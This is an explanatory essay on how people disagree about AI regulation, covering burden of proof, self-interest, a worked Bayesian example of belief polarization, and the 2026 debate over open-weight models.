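When interpreting their biology trials, Anthropic looked for evidence that a model was safe, and Amazon for evidence that it was harmful. Governments also have to choose which kind of evidence to look for.

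In a reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that a restriction is harder to justify if it rests on anticipated harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Their example is encryption software, which the American government once tried to restrict because criminals might use it. Officials opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive later rolled the restrictions back, and online banking now depends on encryption.

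The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone who expects superintelligence can argue the reverse, that waiting for proof of harm would make things much worse if AI turns out not to be normal. Each side assumes that its own approach, if mistaken, would do less harm than the other's.

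Whether to demand proof of harm before making a rule probably depends on whether people can recover from the harm. Demanding proof is much riskier for biological weapons than for fraud, because a government can repeal a bad rule, though it may take years, but cannot undo an epidemic.

### Money and reputation

Anthropic and LeCun both have a commercial interest in what they say about language models, and strict rules may help a large company by keeping out smaller rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, and they write that the essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done.

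People can accuse every side of self-interest, so the accusation gives little reason to favor one side over another. A side's self-interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, such as the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but it does not refute that side's argument.

### How the same result can move two people apart

Even two careful, impartial people can see the same result and still disagree. Suppose a believer gives an 80% chance to the claim that language models lead to general intelligence, while a doubter gives it 10%. A model then proves a famous theorem. Both think this had a 30% chance of happening if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, so the result is three times as likely if the claim is true.

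Each person works out the probability that the claim is true and the result occurs, and the probability that the claim is false and the result occurs anyway. Since the result did occur, one of these two cases must hold, so the person's new belief in the claim is the first probability divided by the sum of both.

| | Claim true, result occurs | Claim false, result occurs | New belief in the claim |
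|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 80% × 30% = 24% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 24 / 26 ≈ 92% |
| Doubter | 10% × 30% = 3% | 90% × 10% = 9% | 3 / 12 = 25% |

Both have become more confident in the claim, but the doubter still thinks it is probably false. Neither has made a mistake.

More evidence of this kind would eventually bring their estimates together. The doubter starts with odds of 1 to 9, and each result triples them. Four results multiply the odds by 81, to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. This assumes the results are independent, which real ones often are not. Scores on several benchmarks may all rise because of the same new training method, in which case they should count for less.

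Now suppose the doubter interprets the theorem differently. The collaboration that proved the Riemann hypothesis could not produce a readable explanation of the proof, and the doubter thinks a system on its way to general intelligence would probably have managed both. The doubter therefore gives this uneven result an 8% chance if the claim is true and 10% if it is false:

Claim true: 10% × 8% = 0.8%

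Claim false: 90% × 10% = 9%

New belief: 0.8 / 9.8 ≈ 8%

The believer has gone from 80% to 92% and the doubter from 10% to 8%, so the same theorem has widened the gap between them from 70 percentage points to 84. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that people can move apart in this way without breaking the standard rules for revising beliefs.

People may also disagree about the source. CAS LMU, a research centre at the University of Munich, explains in a post that people's views can diverge because they trust different sources, even if they agree about the subject itself. Suppose the doubter learns of the theorem from a company, cannot check the proof, and thinks there is an even chance that the company would announce a success whatever its model had done. The announcement then had a 65% chance of being made if the claim is true and a 55% chance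 if it is false, so the doubter's belief rises only to about 12%, instead of 25%. Outsiders are in roughly this position when a company keeps most of its evidence secret, as Anthropic did with the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. By contrast, anyone could run the checker on the proofs of the actual theorems of 2026.

These rules do not justify every stubborn opinion. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that under the standard theory people cannot expect evidence to shift their beliefs in a particular direction on average. If a success would lower the doubter's confidence in the claim, a failure must raise it. In this example, a failure would raise it only from 10% to about 10.2%, because failure was already likely.

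A sceptic breaks this rule by becoming more sceptical both when models fail a puzzle and when they solve it. So does an enthusiast who becomes more confident after every success, taking it as evidence of intelligence, and after every failure, blaming the test. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, and therefore rejects the standard assumptions.

### A shared premise, and the fight over open weights

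Both readings assume that serious misuse requires a highly capable model. A model that cannot solve problems in biology will not help anyone make a virus. People who fear an AI-assisted epidemic have therefore accepted part of what believers in general intelligence say about these systems. Someone who thinks language models are hopelessly unreliable has less reason to fear them in a terrorist's hands. Minor misuse does not require such capability, since a model as weak as GPT-2 can write spam.

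Because they share this premise, both sides can support testing powerful models and limiting what agents can access. They disagree about open-weight models.

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led an open letter against premature restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that open models let many researchers look for faults and give defenders tools comparable to attackers'. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

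Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while closed laboratories sell access to models that only they have. The prediction is imperfect, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they offer mostly closed models. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

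Dario Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never called for a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using these models would not stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that openness generally favours defenders. In biology, an attacker with a good enough model might be able to make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

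The Next Web noted that in June Anthropic had made an argument much like the letter's, objecting that restricting its own models would not remove an ability that rival models shared. The charge of inconsistency is partly fair, but Anthropic was able to switch those models off for everyone, which nobody could do with a model already on thousands of private computers.

How dangerous open weights seem depends on whom a person fears. For people who fear terrorists, what matters most is that open models lack filters and cannot be recalled. For people who fear a company or government controlling the best AI, publishing the weights spreads that power more widely. People who fear the models themselves have reasons both for and against open weights. Outside researchers can study an open model for signs of misalignment, but no one can shut down every copy if they find some.

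Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why a policy that suits one fear may fail against another. Training the most advanced model takes a huge cluster of chips, so governments have some chance of controlling who can do it. But any particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known virus, gets cheaper every year. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Export controls on chips might therefore slow the race to superintelligence, but can do little to stop someone misusing an old model on a home computer.

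Toner calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and would use it to build defences such as better security and disease monitoring. She says this plan is meant for misuse, not for an AI takeover. She also suspects that some campaigners for strict controls use misuse as a "fig leaf" for their fear of a takeover, because terrorism sounds like a more respectable concern. If so, critics may respond to the misuse argument rather than the campaigners' real one. Rules that seem excessive for stopping criminals might be reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

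Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer defences to restrictions. They estimate that restricting access would gain a few months at most, and that strict enforcement would require licences for models and government control over published research. The value of that delay depends on the threat, since a few months is long enough to repair a lot of software but too short to prepare for a new virus. This weakens the case for relying on delay in biology, but it also means the defences they recommend may not be ready in time.

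*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers could release a model more openly if they had stronger evidence that it was safe. The paper found no common standard for deciding how open a release should be. Its proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas Huang's letter calls for evidence of harm before restrictions.

An American rule alone would not settle the matter, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and that China had not decided how to balance them. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, were still asking whether anyone could enforce a ban on open-weight models. A ban would certainly come too late for copies people have already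 downloaded.
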